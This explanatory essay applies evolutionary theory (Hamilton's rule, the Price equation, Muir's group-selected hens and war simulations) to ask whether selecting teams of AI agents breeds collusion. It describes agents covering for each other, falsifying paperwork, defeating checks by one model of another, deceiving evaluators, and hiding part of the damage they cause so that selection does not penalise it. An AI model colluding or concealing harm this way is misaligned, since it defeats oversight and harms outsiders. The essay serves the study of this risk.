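# Can selection pressure on groups of AI agents produce collusion instead of cooperation?

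## What collusion is, and what selection acts on

Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group or defeats what the group's overseer intended. Two firms that agree to keep prices high collude against their customers, and two pupils who swap answers in an exam collude against their teacher. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, can also collude. Today, an agent is usually a language model with access to tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, and they train, copy or retire them according to how well they score. This is a form of selection because variants that score better persist or multiply more, so their traits spread.

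Biologists have understood since the 1960s how selection can spread cooperation, even when cooperating puts the individual at a disadvantage. Cooperation among AI agents could benefit everyone, or it could raise the agents' own score while harming customers, bystanders or the people who check the work. Which kind of cooperation selection favours depends largely on whose payoff the score includes.

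### Cooperation and collusion in one payoff table

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits others at some sacrifice or risk to the one who does it. An outsider is anyone affected by a group's behaviour whose payoff does not count towards the group's score. Suppose agent A can spend one hour on a favour that saves agent B three hours, and B can do the same for A. The favour might be writing reusable code, which leaves nobody else worse off. Or it might be marking the other agent's paperwork complete when it is not, so that a customer has to spend the three hours instead.

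| What the agents do | Agent A | Agent B | Outsider, if the favour is useful code | Outsider, if the favour is false paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do the favour | +2 | +2 | 0 | −6 |
| Only A does it | −1 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Only B does it | +3 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Neither does it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' own payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent saves an hour by refusing to help, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both help than if both refuse. Mutual help gains the agents four hours in total, whether they produce useful code or false paperwork. With useful code, the world is also four hours better off, but with false paperwork the customer loses six hours. Only the effect on outsiders distinguishes cooperation from collusion, and a training process that scores only the two agents does not measure that effect.

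A prosocial norm is a shared, enforced rule of behaviour that benefits a group's members and also benefits, or at least does not harm, outsiders. "Never close unfinished paperwork, and report any agent that does" would be a prosocial norm. "Always cover for a colleague" could be just as widely shared and strictly enforced, but it would sustain the collusion.

Collusion sometimes harms the overseer, meaning the person, organisation or program that sets, checks or grades the agents' work. When agents pass each other the answers to a test, the overseer loses the information the test was meant to provide, although no customer loses anything that day.

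Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish collusion from two other ways groups of AI agents fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal cannot align their actions. In one experiment, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to move to opposite sides of the road for emergency vehicles. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. They cite a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

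Collusion is cooperation between agents where people wanted them to compete, as in a market, or wanted one agent to check another. In miscoordination and conflict, people want the agents to cooperate and they do not. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating. They expect that conflict and collusion may get worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better at achieving. Several proposals for making AI safe, such as having one model search for faults in another's answers, depend on agents not cooperating.

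Their definition is close to the one above but differs in emphasis in two ways. They note that collusion in law and economics usually implies secrecy and often intent, and that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading program. Collusion is also usually divided into explicit, in which the parties communicate, and tacit, which needs no agreement or message. They doubt that this distinction will hold for agents whose communication can look very unlike ours. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion among the main open problems. This is hard because, as the payoff table shows, an observer who watches only how willingly the agents help each other sees the same thing in both cases.

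Hammond and colleagues treat selection pressure as one of seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. The others are information asymmetries, network effects, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group as a whole has) and security. Much of what they write about selection concerns conflict, since agents that developers select for outdoing other agents may turn out aggressive or deceptive. One obvious remedy is to score the whole team together, but this raises the concern that the agents will collude.

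### What selection needs, and what it can act on in AI

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), they pass their differences on (heredity), and the differences affect how many descendants they leave (differential propagation, or fitness). Wherever all three hold, the population changes. The conditions don't specify genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work equally well. They also don't require scarcity. For example, two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

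The word "individual" can also mean a whole population. Selection is then group-level, and entire groups persist or multiply according to the group's score. Within-group selection acts on a group's members according to their individual scores, and it can oppose group-level selection. Lewontin's example is a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside a cell, the mutant particles crowd out the normal ones, but a mould that contains only mutant particles dies, so selection among moulds favours the normal kind. Lewontin also complained that biologists had accepted selection above the level of the individual with almost no direct experimental evidence. The geneticist William Muir later helped to fill that gap by breeding hens from the most productive cages.

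At least four kinds of thing in AI meet the three conditions. The first is a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces many answers and a grader scores them, acts on these weights. The second is prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, which spread when people or programs copy the ones that worked and alter them slightly. The third is whole models, which compete for users and stay in use or not depending on the decisions of developers, customers and regulators. The fourth is teams of agents, which multiply when a developer keeps the team with the best joint score and discards the rest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection in the full sense may come to dominate AI development. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for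 self-designing AIs*, stresses that the process would differ radically from biology when AI systems design their successors and humans allot the computing power. The more modest claim that some traits vary, pass to copies and affect how many copies there are does not depend on who is right.

The claim is least obvious for weights, since reinforcement learning adjusts one model, with no apparent population to select from. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats the model's possible answers as the population. Each training step makes some answers more probable and others less. The ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one serves as its fitness, and the average level of any trait, such as flattery, changes by the covariance between that ratio and the trait.

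The test used a small language model that learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs when suggestions were right 50% of the time, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. When suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less, the effect stayed near zero. Training never rewarded deference itself, but deference accompanied correct answers and became more common along with them.

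Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Collusion can therefore spread without anyone rewarding it directly, as long as agents that collude tend to score better. In the same experiment, runs under identical conditions had different outcomes, so selection does not fully determine the result.

### Collusion without selection

An agent may also collude simply because it works out, within a single run, that collusion pays. In the theory of repeated games, as Idowu and colleagues summarise it, collusion comes easily when a few parties meet repeatedly and can watch each other, the joint gains are large, newcomers cannot easily enter, and members can detect and punish cheating while outside monitoring is weak. A capable language model in such a situation can see the opportunity without earlier generations having been selected for collusion.

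Copies of the same model have a further reason to do each other favours. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-duplicate, an agent can reason that the duplicate will probably reach the same conclusion it does. The realistic outcomes are then that both do the favour or neither does, and both agents are better off if they do it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Hammond and colleagues discuss it as a possible way out of conflict, but the argument depends only on the agents' own payoffs, so it applies equally whether the favour is writing useful code or falsifying paperwork.

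If the agents reason their way into collusion, the overseer can stop it by changing the incentives or instructions in that run, but if selection has built it in, the overseer has to change what the score rewards. To show that selection is the cause, an experimenter needs to see collusion become more common over successive rounds of copying and compare the rise with a neutral control, which has the same copying and variation but no preference for high scores. If collusion rises just as fast in the control, chance or some bias in the copying explains the rise.

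Selection can favour ways of reasoning as well as behaviours. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, presents a toy model of when reinforcement learning favours an AI that thinks about what will earn reward over one that merely behaves in rewarded ways. In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it starts out rare, provided the training tasks are varied enough. This is a mathematical illustration, not a measurement of a real system, but if it is roughly right, training could produce agents that have never colluded before and work out how to do so when they first meet.

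### Hamilton's rule

The standard condition for costly help to spread comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who published it in the 1960s. Altruism evolves if

**rb > c**

where b is the fitness benefit to the recipient, c is the fitness cost to the donor and r is the relatedness between them. A gene for helping a sibling can spread because the sibling probably carries the gene too.

In its modern version, relatedness (r) is a statistic rather than a fact about family trees. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines it as the slope of a regression of the partner's trait on one's own. For a trait that an individual either has or lacks, such as cooperation, r is the share of cooperators among the partners of cooperators minus the share of cooperators among the partners of non-cooperators. It is 1 when each kind meets only its own, 0 when both kinds have the same mix of partners,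 and negative when cooperators are less likely than non-cooperators to meet a cooperator.

Kinship is therefore only one way to raise r. *The inclusive fitness controversy*, a 2017 paper, notes that the rule also covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, named after an imaginary gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Among AI agents, a recognition signal, meaning a mark or opening move by which group members identify each other, would serve the same function as the beard. A scheduler that happens to put copies of the same model on the same team would also raise r. But being copies is not enough, because r compares cooperators with the rest of the population. If every agent is the same, selection has no variation to act on.

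Researchers disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) reports positions ranging from "almost never holds" to a claim of complete generality. He argues that there are many Hamilton-like rules, one for each statistical model of how traits affect fitness, and that all of them are arithmetically correct, but b and c have a useful meaning only when the model fits the case. For example, he simulated data in which fitness depends on the square of a trait and the true linear effect is zero. A straight-line fit gave a linear effect of 0.984, even though the equation still balanced perfectly.

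The simple rule may well fit collusion badly. If one honest member can expose the whole group, a single act of covering up is worth little until everyone joins in, so b changes with the number of colluders.

### The Price equation at two levels

To separate what happens between groups from what happens inside them, biologists use an equation that George Price derived in the early 1970s. For groups of equal size it reads

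**w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within groups]**

and the symbols have these meanings:

- z is an individual's trait, here 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else. The average over the whole population, z̄, is then the share of cooperators, and Δz̄ is the change in that share after one round of copying.
- w is an individual's fitness, here its payoff, on the assumption that it leaves copies in proportion to what it earns. The population average is w̄.
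- Z is the average trait in a group, and W is the average fitness in that group.
- Cov(W, Z) is the covariance across groups. For each group, multiply the gap between its W and the average W by the gap between its Z and the average Z, then average the products. The result is positive when groups with more cooperators earn more, and it measures group-level selection.
- Cov(w, z) within groups is the same calculation for the members of a single group, and E means the average of the results over all groups. It is negative when cooperators earn less than their own group-mates, and it measures within-group selection.

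The full equation has one more term, for systematic differences between parents and their copies. This term is zero when copying is faithful, but it would not be zero if somebody rewrote the agents' prompts at every step. Copying does not have to involve reproduction. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the same split to simulated people who share a resource, and counts anyone who imitates another person as that person's descendant.

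The equation is an identity, so it is true of any population. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that someone learning the game needs to know this. The equation defines what counts as selection at each level, but it does not forecast anything, and it gives no reason to expect one level to outweigh the other in general.

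### A worked example

In a simple example, two groups have four agents each, and every agent starts with 2 units. A cooperator gives up 1 unit to produce 3, which its group shares equally, so each member, including the cooperator, receives 0.75. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (2016) analyses a public-goods game of this kind, in which groups with higher average payoffs grow at the expense of the others.

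If one group has three cooperators and the other has one, cooperators make up half of the population. In the first group, the shared pot pays everyone 2.25. Each cooperator ends with 2 − 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and the free-rider with 4.25, for a group average of 3.5. In the other group, the cooperator ends with 1.75 and the three free-riders with 2.75 each, for an average of 2.5. The population average is 3.

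The more cooperative group's payoff is 0.5 above average and its share of cooperators is 0.25 above average. The other group is equally far below average on both. The between-group term is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 = +0.125. Inside each group, cooperators earn 1 unit less than free-riders, and the within-group covariance is −0.1875 in both groups. Adding the between-group and within-group terms gives −0.0625, and dividing by the average payoff of 3 gives a change of −0.021. The cooperators' share therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.479, even though the more cooperative group had the higher average payoff.

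Now rearrange the same eight agents.

| Cooperators in the two groups | Average payoff of each group | Between-group term | Within-group term | Relatedness r | Cooperators' new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −1/3 | 0.417 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.5 and 2.5 | +0.125 | −0.1875 | 0 | 0.479 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 and 2 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |

When all four cooperators are in the same group, the group has no defectors to exploit them, so the within-group term is zero and the cooperators' share rises to 0.667. Hamilton's rule gives the same results. A cooperator contributes 1 and gets 0.75 back, so c is 0.25, and its three group-mates receive 2.25 between them, so b is 2.25. Cooperation spreads when r exceeds 0.25 ÷ 2.25, or one ninth. Of these arrangements, only the one with all four cooperators together exceeds that threshold.

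A developer can get a similar result without sorting the agents. Suppose each agent leaves copies in proportion to its group's average payoff, as happens when a team score decides which teams to keep. Members of a team then have equal fitness, so the within-group term is zero, and even the three-and-one arrangement raises the cooperators' share, to 0.542. The rise is small partly because the free-rider in the better team leaves as many copies as its teammates. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, a 2023 paper on competition among researchers, calls this effect a "shared fate", in which each member's success depends on the group's, so members benefit from helping the group.

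Now suppose that each cooperator takes the 3 units from an outsider instead of producing them. Each still gives up 1 unit, and the group still shares the 3, so every payoff in the example and every term in the equation stays the same. With four such agents in one group, their share still rises from 0.50 to 0.667, but the outsider loses 12 units while the group gains 8. Group-level selection therefore rewards collusion exactly as it rewards cooperation, unless the score includes the outsider's loss.

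If the overseer subtracts the whole loss from the group's payoff, the average in the colluding group drops from 4 to 1, against 2 in the other group, and the colluders' share falls to 0.333. Each act brings the group a net gain of 2 while the outsider loses 3, so selection turns against collusion only when more than two thirds of the loss reaches the score. Agents that can hide a third of the damage escape that selection. Harris finds a related danger in his model of self-designing AI: if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness beyond what its capability contributes, selection favours both deception and capability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling a judge, but an objective score that omits the outsider's loss would still favour the colluders.

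## Hens selected by the cage

The strongest evidence that selecting whole groups can produce real cooperation comes from poultry breeding at Purdue University. Hens that share a cage peck at each other's feathers, and the pecking can turn into cannibalism. Farmers often trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage, but trimming costs money and hurts the hens. William Muir wanted to breed hens that could live together with their beaks intact.

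### Why the best layer can be a bad parent

One hen lays each egg, but how many she lays depends partly on her cage-mates. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, divide the influence of a hen's genes into two parts. Her direct effect, D, is what her genes do to her own output or survival. Her social effect, S, is what they do to the output or survival of each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, her total effect is

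**T = D + (n − 1)S**

Suppose one hen in a cage of nine lays 10 eggs more than average because she drives the others away from the food, and each of the other eight lays 2 fewer. Her total effect is 10 − 16 = −6 eggs. A breeder who ranks hens by their own eggs will choose her, and if her daughters inherit her behaviour, the flock will lay less. Another hen might lay an average number but let each cage-mate lay one egg more. She adds 8 eggs, but the breeder has no reason to choose her.

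Choosing the best individuals favours bullies when D and S are negatively correlated, which is the case in some stocks but not all. For survival in crossbred hens, the review lists genetic correlations between the two of −0.83 to −0.37, so the hens that live longest tend to shorten the lives of others. In purebred hens, the estimates range from −0.31 to 0.18 and are not statistically different from zero.

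Commercial breeders also could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, Muir explains in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview by the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Breeders therefore measured their hens in single cages. A hen that lives alone cannot injure others, so the records did not show how she affected other hens, yet farmers housed her descendants in groups.

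### What happened when Muir selected whole cages

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a programme that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each sire family (hens with the same father) together in one nine-bird cage, then kept or rejected the family as a whole. He also maintained an unselected control line with about as many breeding birds, housed one to a cage.

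| Measure over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Egg weight did not change. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising by about 4% per generation. Eggs per hen housed rose by 160%, mainly because the hens lived longer. If they had survived 348 days but laid at the old rate, each would have produced about 181 eggs, so longer life accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 extra eggs.

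By generation 6, the selected hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as the control hens living alone (9.1%). Muir concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks would save few more lives. But the single cages were an incomplete control, because they could reveal a general change in feed or disease over the years but not a change in lighting or crowding that made hens in groups less violent.

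In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared generation 7 of the selected line with the control line it came from and with a commercial strain. They housed each stock in 48 cages of twelve hens, all with intact beaks. The selected hens had significantly better plumage than either of the other stocks, as Ellen and colleagues report, and did not differ significantly in body weight. Since all three stocks lived under the same conditions, the difference in plumage was probably inherited.

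In the best-known version of the experiment, which Wilson tells in the interview, Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage. After several generations, one cage of nine had only three survivors, which had plucked each other bare. This story is much less well documented than the figures for whole-cage selection. The abstract of the 1996 paper does not mention a line bred this way, and the story is hard to reconcile with Muir's remark that nobody could tell which hen had laid which egg. However, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, write that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse.

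One could also question whether the selected hens were cooperating, since they mainly stopped injuring each other. Under the definition used so far, restraint counts as cooperation if the hen gives something up, such as a better place at the feeder. Muir and colleagues believe the hens did give something up, because they think the genes that raised a hen's own output lowered her cage's output.

### Quail, and a commercial flock

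The quail experiment tested how much the make-up of the cage matters. Muir and colleagues selected birds for their weight at 43 days, keeping them 16 to a cage and feeding them once a day. The birds in a cage all had the same father in one line and different fathers in the other. In both lines, the researchers chose parents with the same statistical method, which combined each bird's own weight with the weights of its relatives.

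The line in family cages gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, and a generation took about five rounds. The line in mixed cages gained 0.13 grams per round, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second half of the experiment, 6.6% of the birds in family cages died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% in mixed cages.

An earlier experiment on the same quail population kept the cages mixed but tried to estimate each bird's social effect. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a paper on rabbits, summarises the results: selection on direct and social effects together added 0.52 grams per hatch. Selection on direct effects alone added no weight, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch.

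A commercial breeding company got weaker results. Over six generations, it housed hens alone and selected them by how long their relatives survived in family cages. Ellen and colleagues report that the line bred for high survival outlived a line bred for low survival by 26 to 29 days in the three generations that allowed a comparison. Compared with an unselected control, the high-survival line lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. Selection was weak because the company had to mate the birds before it knew much about their relatives' survival. Deaths from cannibalism also varied strongly with light, crowding and climate, which is a reason to give Muir's side-by-side comparison more weight than the fall from 68% to 8.8%.

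### Group selection or kin selection?

The hens in each cage were at least half-sisters, so Hamilton's rule can explain why they came to harm each other less, without reference to groups. Muir called his method group selection, but Craig and Muir also describe the selected line as bred on "kin's group performance".

*Social semantics*, by West, Griffin and Gardner, treats the kin-selection and group-selection descriptions as equivalent. It opens with the biologist Alan Grafen's remark that the difference in approach is "purely didactic", and warns that scientists can end up in disputes merely because they use words differently. Putting sisters together makes the cages differ more from each other and the hens within each cage differ less. A kin-selection theorist describes this as higher relatedness and a group-selection theorist as more variation between groups, but both predict the same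 change in the flock. Hamilton's rule and the Price equation likewise gave the same result for the eight agents in the earlier worked example.

Wilson, who has defended group selection for decades, proposes a simple test of it in Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection*. Researchers score a set of groups, breed from the best and check whether the next generation's average moves in the selected direction. If it does, group selection works, at least in the laboratory. Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober also object to averaging an individual's success over all groups, because the average alone doesn't show what happens within each group. Cooperators can do better on average while losing to their own group-mates in every group.

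The geneticist Charles Goodnight defines multilevel selection broadly, as variation in individuals' fitness that comes both from their own properties and from those of their group. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, by Marín, Clark and colleagues, adopts his definition and counts 280 studies that support multilevel selection, 180 of them laboratory experiments. The review counts a study as support if it measured selection at more than one level, even if selection at the higher level was not stronger. The count is a good answer to the claim that selection above the individual lacks evidence, but the review leaves out kinship and does not address the claim that kin selection describes the same events.

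Equivalent descriptions can still draw attention to different things that a breeder can change. Ellen and colleagues calculated the expected change in survival time, in days per generation, for crossbred hens under equally strong selection:

| How the breeder chooses parents | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individuals | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Best cages | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

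A model predicts that the breeder can turn a loss into a gain either by housing full sisters together or by selecting whole cages, and that doing both works best. It also predicts that whole-cage selection works even among unrelated hens. Kin selection can explain this too, because the hens in each cage are bred or rejected together. Experiments on flour beetles are consistent with these predictions, since selecting randomly formed groups for population size worked while selecting individuals did not.

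The equivalence view seems right about the mathematics, and it does not undermine Muir's result. A harder objection is that the result may have little bearing on nature. Muir and colleagues list the conditions in which classical group selection is most effective: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and no survivors from failed groups. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature. Muir could impose it because he decided which hens lived together and which bred. A developer who trains teams of AI agents has similar control, so the rarity of these conditions in nature is little reason to expect group-level selection to be weak in AI training.

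The team's score may not have to count for more than the individual's. For quail housed with half-siblings or closer relatives, Muir and colleagues calculate that weighting cage-mates' performance about a fifth as heavily as a bird's own would achieve nearly as much as full group selection. It would also cause less inbreeding, a serious drawback of keeping or rejecting entire families.

### The victims were inside the cage

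Muir's method had a benign outcome because the victims of aggression lived in the same cage as the aggressor. When a hen killed a neighbour, the cage lost the eggs that neighbour would have laid, and the aggressor's family became less likely to breed. The method rewarded the cage's egg output rather than kindness itself, and the easiest way to raise output was for the hens to stop killing each other.

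The quail experiment shows that recording a harm is not enough if it doesn't count against those who caused it. In both lines, the researchers gave any bird that died before weighing a weight of zero. In the family cages, that zero lowered the estimated value of the killer's family. In the mixed cages, it counted against the victim's family, and the killer's family lost nothing.

Suppose neighbouring cages had shared a feeding trough. A hen might take food from the next cage, lay one extra egg herself and leave enough for each of her eight cage-mates to lay half an egg more. Her cage gains 5 eggs. If each of the nine hens next door lays one egg fewer, the poultry house loses 4 overall. Whole-cage selection would still favour her family, because her cage's score includes the 5 eggs gained but not the 9 lost next door. It might favour her family even if her own cage gained nothing, because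 the breeder keeps the highest-ranked cages, and a cage can rise in the ranking when its rivals do worse. Hens in the winning cages could live together peacefully while total egg production fell.

As a doctoral student, Muir had seen something similar when he selected individual flour beetles for their ability to survive in groups on very little food. The beetles evolved to grow faster, pupate first and eat the slower pupae. Selecting whole groups would have discouraged beetles from eating members of their own group, but not from eating another group's pupae if they could reach them.

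In Muir's experiment, hens in different cages could not harm each other, so selection never acted on how they treated outsiders. Research on pigs suggests that animals that are peaceful within their group are not necessarily peaceful towards strangers. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment that selected pigs for one generation according to their genetic effect on the growth of pen-mates. Pigs with a better effect on growth bit their pen-mates less and damaged their tails less, but were no less aggressive when first mixed with strangers.

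Muir recalls a harsher outcome at the breeding company Newsham Hybrids, where group selection had quickly improved the pigs' welfare. The company's new owners later got rid of the group-selected lines, calling them "a bunch of pacifists" that took a beating when mixed with other pigs. Since farms commonly mix pigs from different breeds, the owners decided that aggressive pigs were the better product.

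## Simulations in which altruism and hostility to outsiders evolve together

Muir's hens could not reach the birds in other cages, but in computer simulations of early human tribes, groups can reach each other. In the best-known of these, by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, groups could attack each other, and the winners took the losers' places. Self-sacrifice for one's own group could then spread together with hostility to other groups. Choi and Bowles call this combination parochial altruism, and it is a form of collusion by the definition used so far.

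### Four types of forager

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, gave each simulated person two inherited traits. Altruists pay to produce a public good, such as shared information or insurance against bad luck, and non-altruists do not. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, and tolerant people deal with them peacefully. When a group has a peaceful meeting with another group, its members receive these payoffs:

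| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | bA − c | bA − c + gnT |
| Non-altruist | bA | bA + gnT |

A is the share of altruists in the person's own group, T is the share of tolerant people in the other group, and n is the number of people in a group. If the meeting is hostile, nobody receives the last term, gnT. The main simulations used a public-good benefit b of 0.02, a cost c of 0.01, a gain from peaceful contact g of 0.001, and groups of 26.

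An altruist gives up 0.01 to create 0.02 for the group but gets back only a 26th of that, about 0.0008. Each person therefore does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. A tolerant person can gain up to 0.026 when everyone in the other group is tolerant too, which is more than twice what an altruist gives up, and a hostile person forgoes that gain.

Only parochial altruists fight. Parochial non-altruists are hostile but will not risk their lives for the group.

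### How groups meet and fight

The program starts with 20 groups made up entirely of tolerant non-altruists and runs for 50,000 generations. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* lists what happens in each one:

1. Two groups meet. The chance of peace is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. If half of each group is tolerant, three meetings in four are hostile.
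2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore avoid war.
3. The group with more fighters wins with a probability of one half plus half the gap. Otherwise the war is a draw.
4. Each fighter on either side dies with a probability of 14%. If one side loses, each of its surviving members then dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap.
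5. Children of the winning group take the places of the dead in both groups.
6. Members play the public-goods game and have children in proportion to their share of the group's payoff. A child takes each trait from either parent at random.
7. A quarter of each group moves to randomly chosen groups. Mutation, at a rate of 0.5%, occasionally gives a child a random type.

Suppose 18 of the 26 people in one group are parochial altruists, and 13 of the 26 in the other. The difference between these shares is 5/26, or 0.19, so a hostile meeting leads to war about one time in five, and the stronger group wins about 60% of those wars. When it wins, it loses two or three fighters. About 13 people in the losing group die, half of its members, and the victors' children replace them.

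Step 6 makes the test harder for the theory because the inheritance rule does not tie altruism to hostility. When a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist have a child, the child is equally likely to be any of the four types.

### Why the two traits need each other

The simulated populations spend most of their time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists and about 15% are parochial. Only 4% are both, and 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people have each trait. On average in this state, two thirds of the population are parochial altruists, three quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6% of the population per generation. Switches between the states are rare but quick, sometimes taking fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

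Tolerant altruists, who help their own group without attacking others, are uncommon in both states. Altruism alone fails because every group has room for exactly 26 people, so a group of altruists raises no more children than a group of free-riders. In the Price equation, the between-group term is zero in peacetime, leaving only the negative within-group term. Hostility alone also fails, because parochial non-altruists lose the gains from peaceful contact without adding any fighters to their group.

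Together, the traits allow altruism to spread because hostility leads to wars, altruists win them, and the winners' children replace the losers. A parochial altruist would still expect to have more children by switching to another type, even after accounting for the group's greater risk of losing. The type persists because wars happen mainly between unequal groups, so parochial altruists tend to fight and beat groups that have fewer of them. Their sacrifice therefore mostly benefits other parochial altruists. Relatedness, r, in Hamilton's rule measures this tendency for altruists to benefit each other, which in these simulations comes from the pattern of fighting rather than from kinship.

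In peace, too, the gains from tolerance go mainly to other tolerant people, because two groups cooperate only when both have many tolerant members. A parochial person also gives up less as hostility spreads. In a peaceful meeting, the loss is 0.022 with a group that is 85% tolerant, but only 0.004 with a group that is 15% tolerant. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70% of the population, because above that level most groups are too evenly matched to fight.

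In the earlier example of eight agents, an outsider's loss had no effect on group-level selection. In this model, the winning group benefits from the other group's losses, because each death in the losing group opens a place for a winner's child. A developer who replaces the losing team of AI agents with copies of the winning team would create a similar incentive, if one team can lower another's score.

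The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the same trait makes people contribute to the public good and risk their lives in war. In *Ancestral War and the Evolutionary Origins of "Heroism"*, Smirnov, Arrow and colleagues simulated these as separate traits and found that war selects strongly for heroism, meaning a willingness to risk one's life fighting for the group, but only weakly for a general tendency towards altruism.

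The other assumption is the limit on group size, which Choi and Bowles chose to make altruism hard to evolve and so isolate the role of war. But the limit also prevents altruistic groups from spreading peacefully. Groups of Muir's hens could do so because the best cages supplied more of the next generation. The simulation therefore shows only that altruism can depend on enemies when conquest is the sole way for a group to expand.

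### What tips the model towards tolerance

Choi and Bowles varied the main settings to see which of them made parochial altruists and war deaths less common.

| Setting | Main simulations | Change that reduces parochial altruism | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 26 | Larger groups | Groups differ less from each other, so fewer wars start and each one has less effect |
| Migration per generation | 25% | More migration | Same reason |
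| Deaths among the losers | 2.5 times the gap in fighters | Fewer deaths | Victory opens fewer places for the winners' children |
| Deaths among fighters | 14% | A very high rate | Few parochial altruists survive |

As fighters' death rate rose, war at first killed a larger share of the population, and the share fell only when so few fighters survived that wars became rare. Plausible changes in the cost and benefit of altruism made little difference. Parochial altruism did better when the winning fighters spared more of the losers and had children with the survivors, because the fighters themselves then became the parents of the next generation.

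Greater gains from peaceful contact should also favour tolerance, since hostile groups would miss out on more. *The evolution of peace* gives a reason to think these gains were large for humans: exchange between groups spread ideas, materials and goods, adding to the culture that later generations could build on.

Mixing members between groups makes the groups more alike, which weakens selection for attacking outsiders but also weakens group-level selection for helping one's own group, as in the mixed cages of Muir's quail. Designers of a selection process can avoid this trade-off by reducing what a group can gain from another's defeat.

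### Favouring one's own kind without war

*The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, describes a simulation without fighting. Its agents occupied squares on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent had one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for neighbours of other colours. These rules allow four strategies: help everyone, help nobody, help only one's own colour (which Hammond and Axelrod called ethnocentric), or help only other colours.

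In each round, an agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. An agent that reproduces places its offspring on an empty square next to its own, and each agent has a 10% chance of dying. One newcomer with random traits arrives per round, and each trait mutates in 0.5% of births. At the end of 2,000-round runs, 76% of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25% that would result if selection favoured no strategy.

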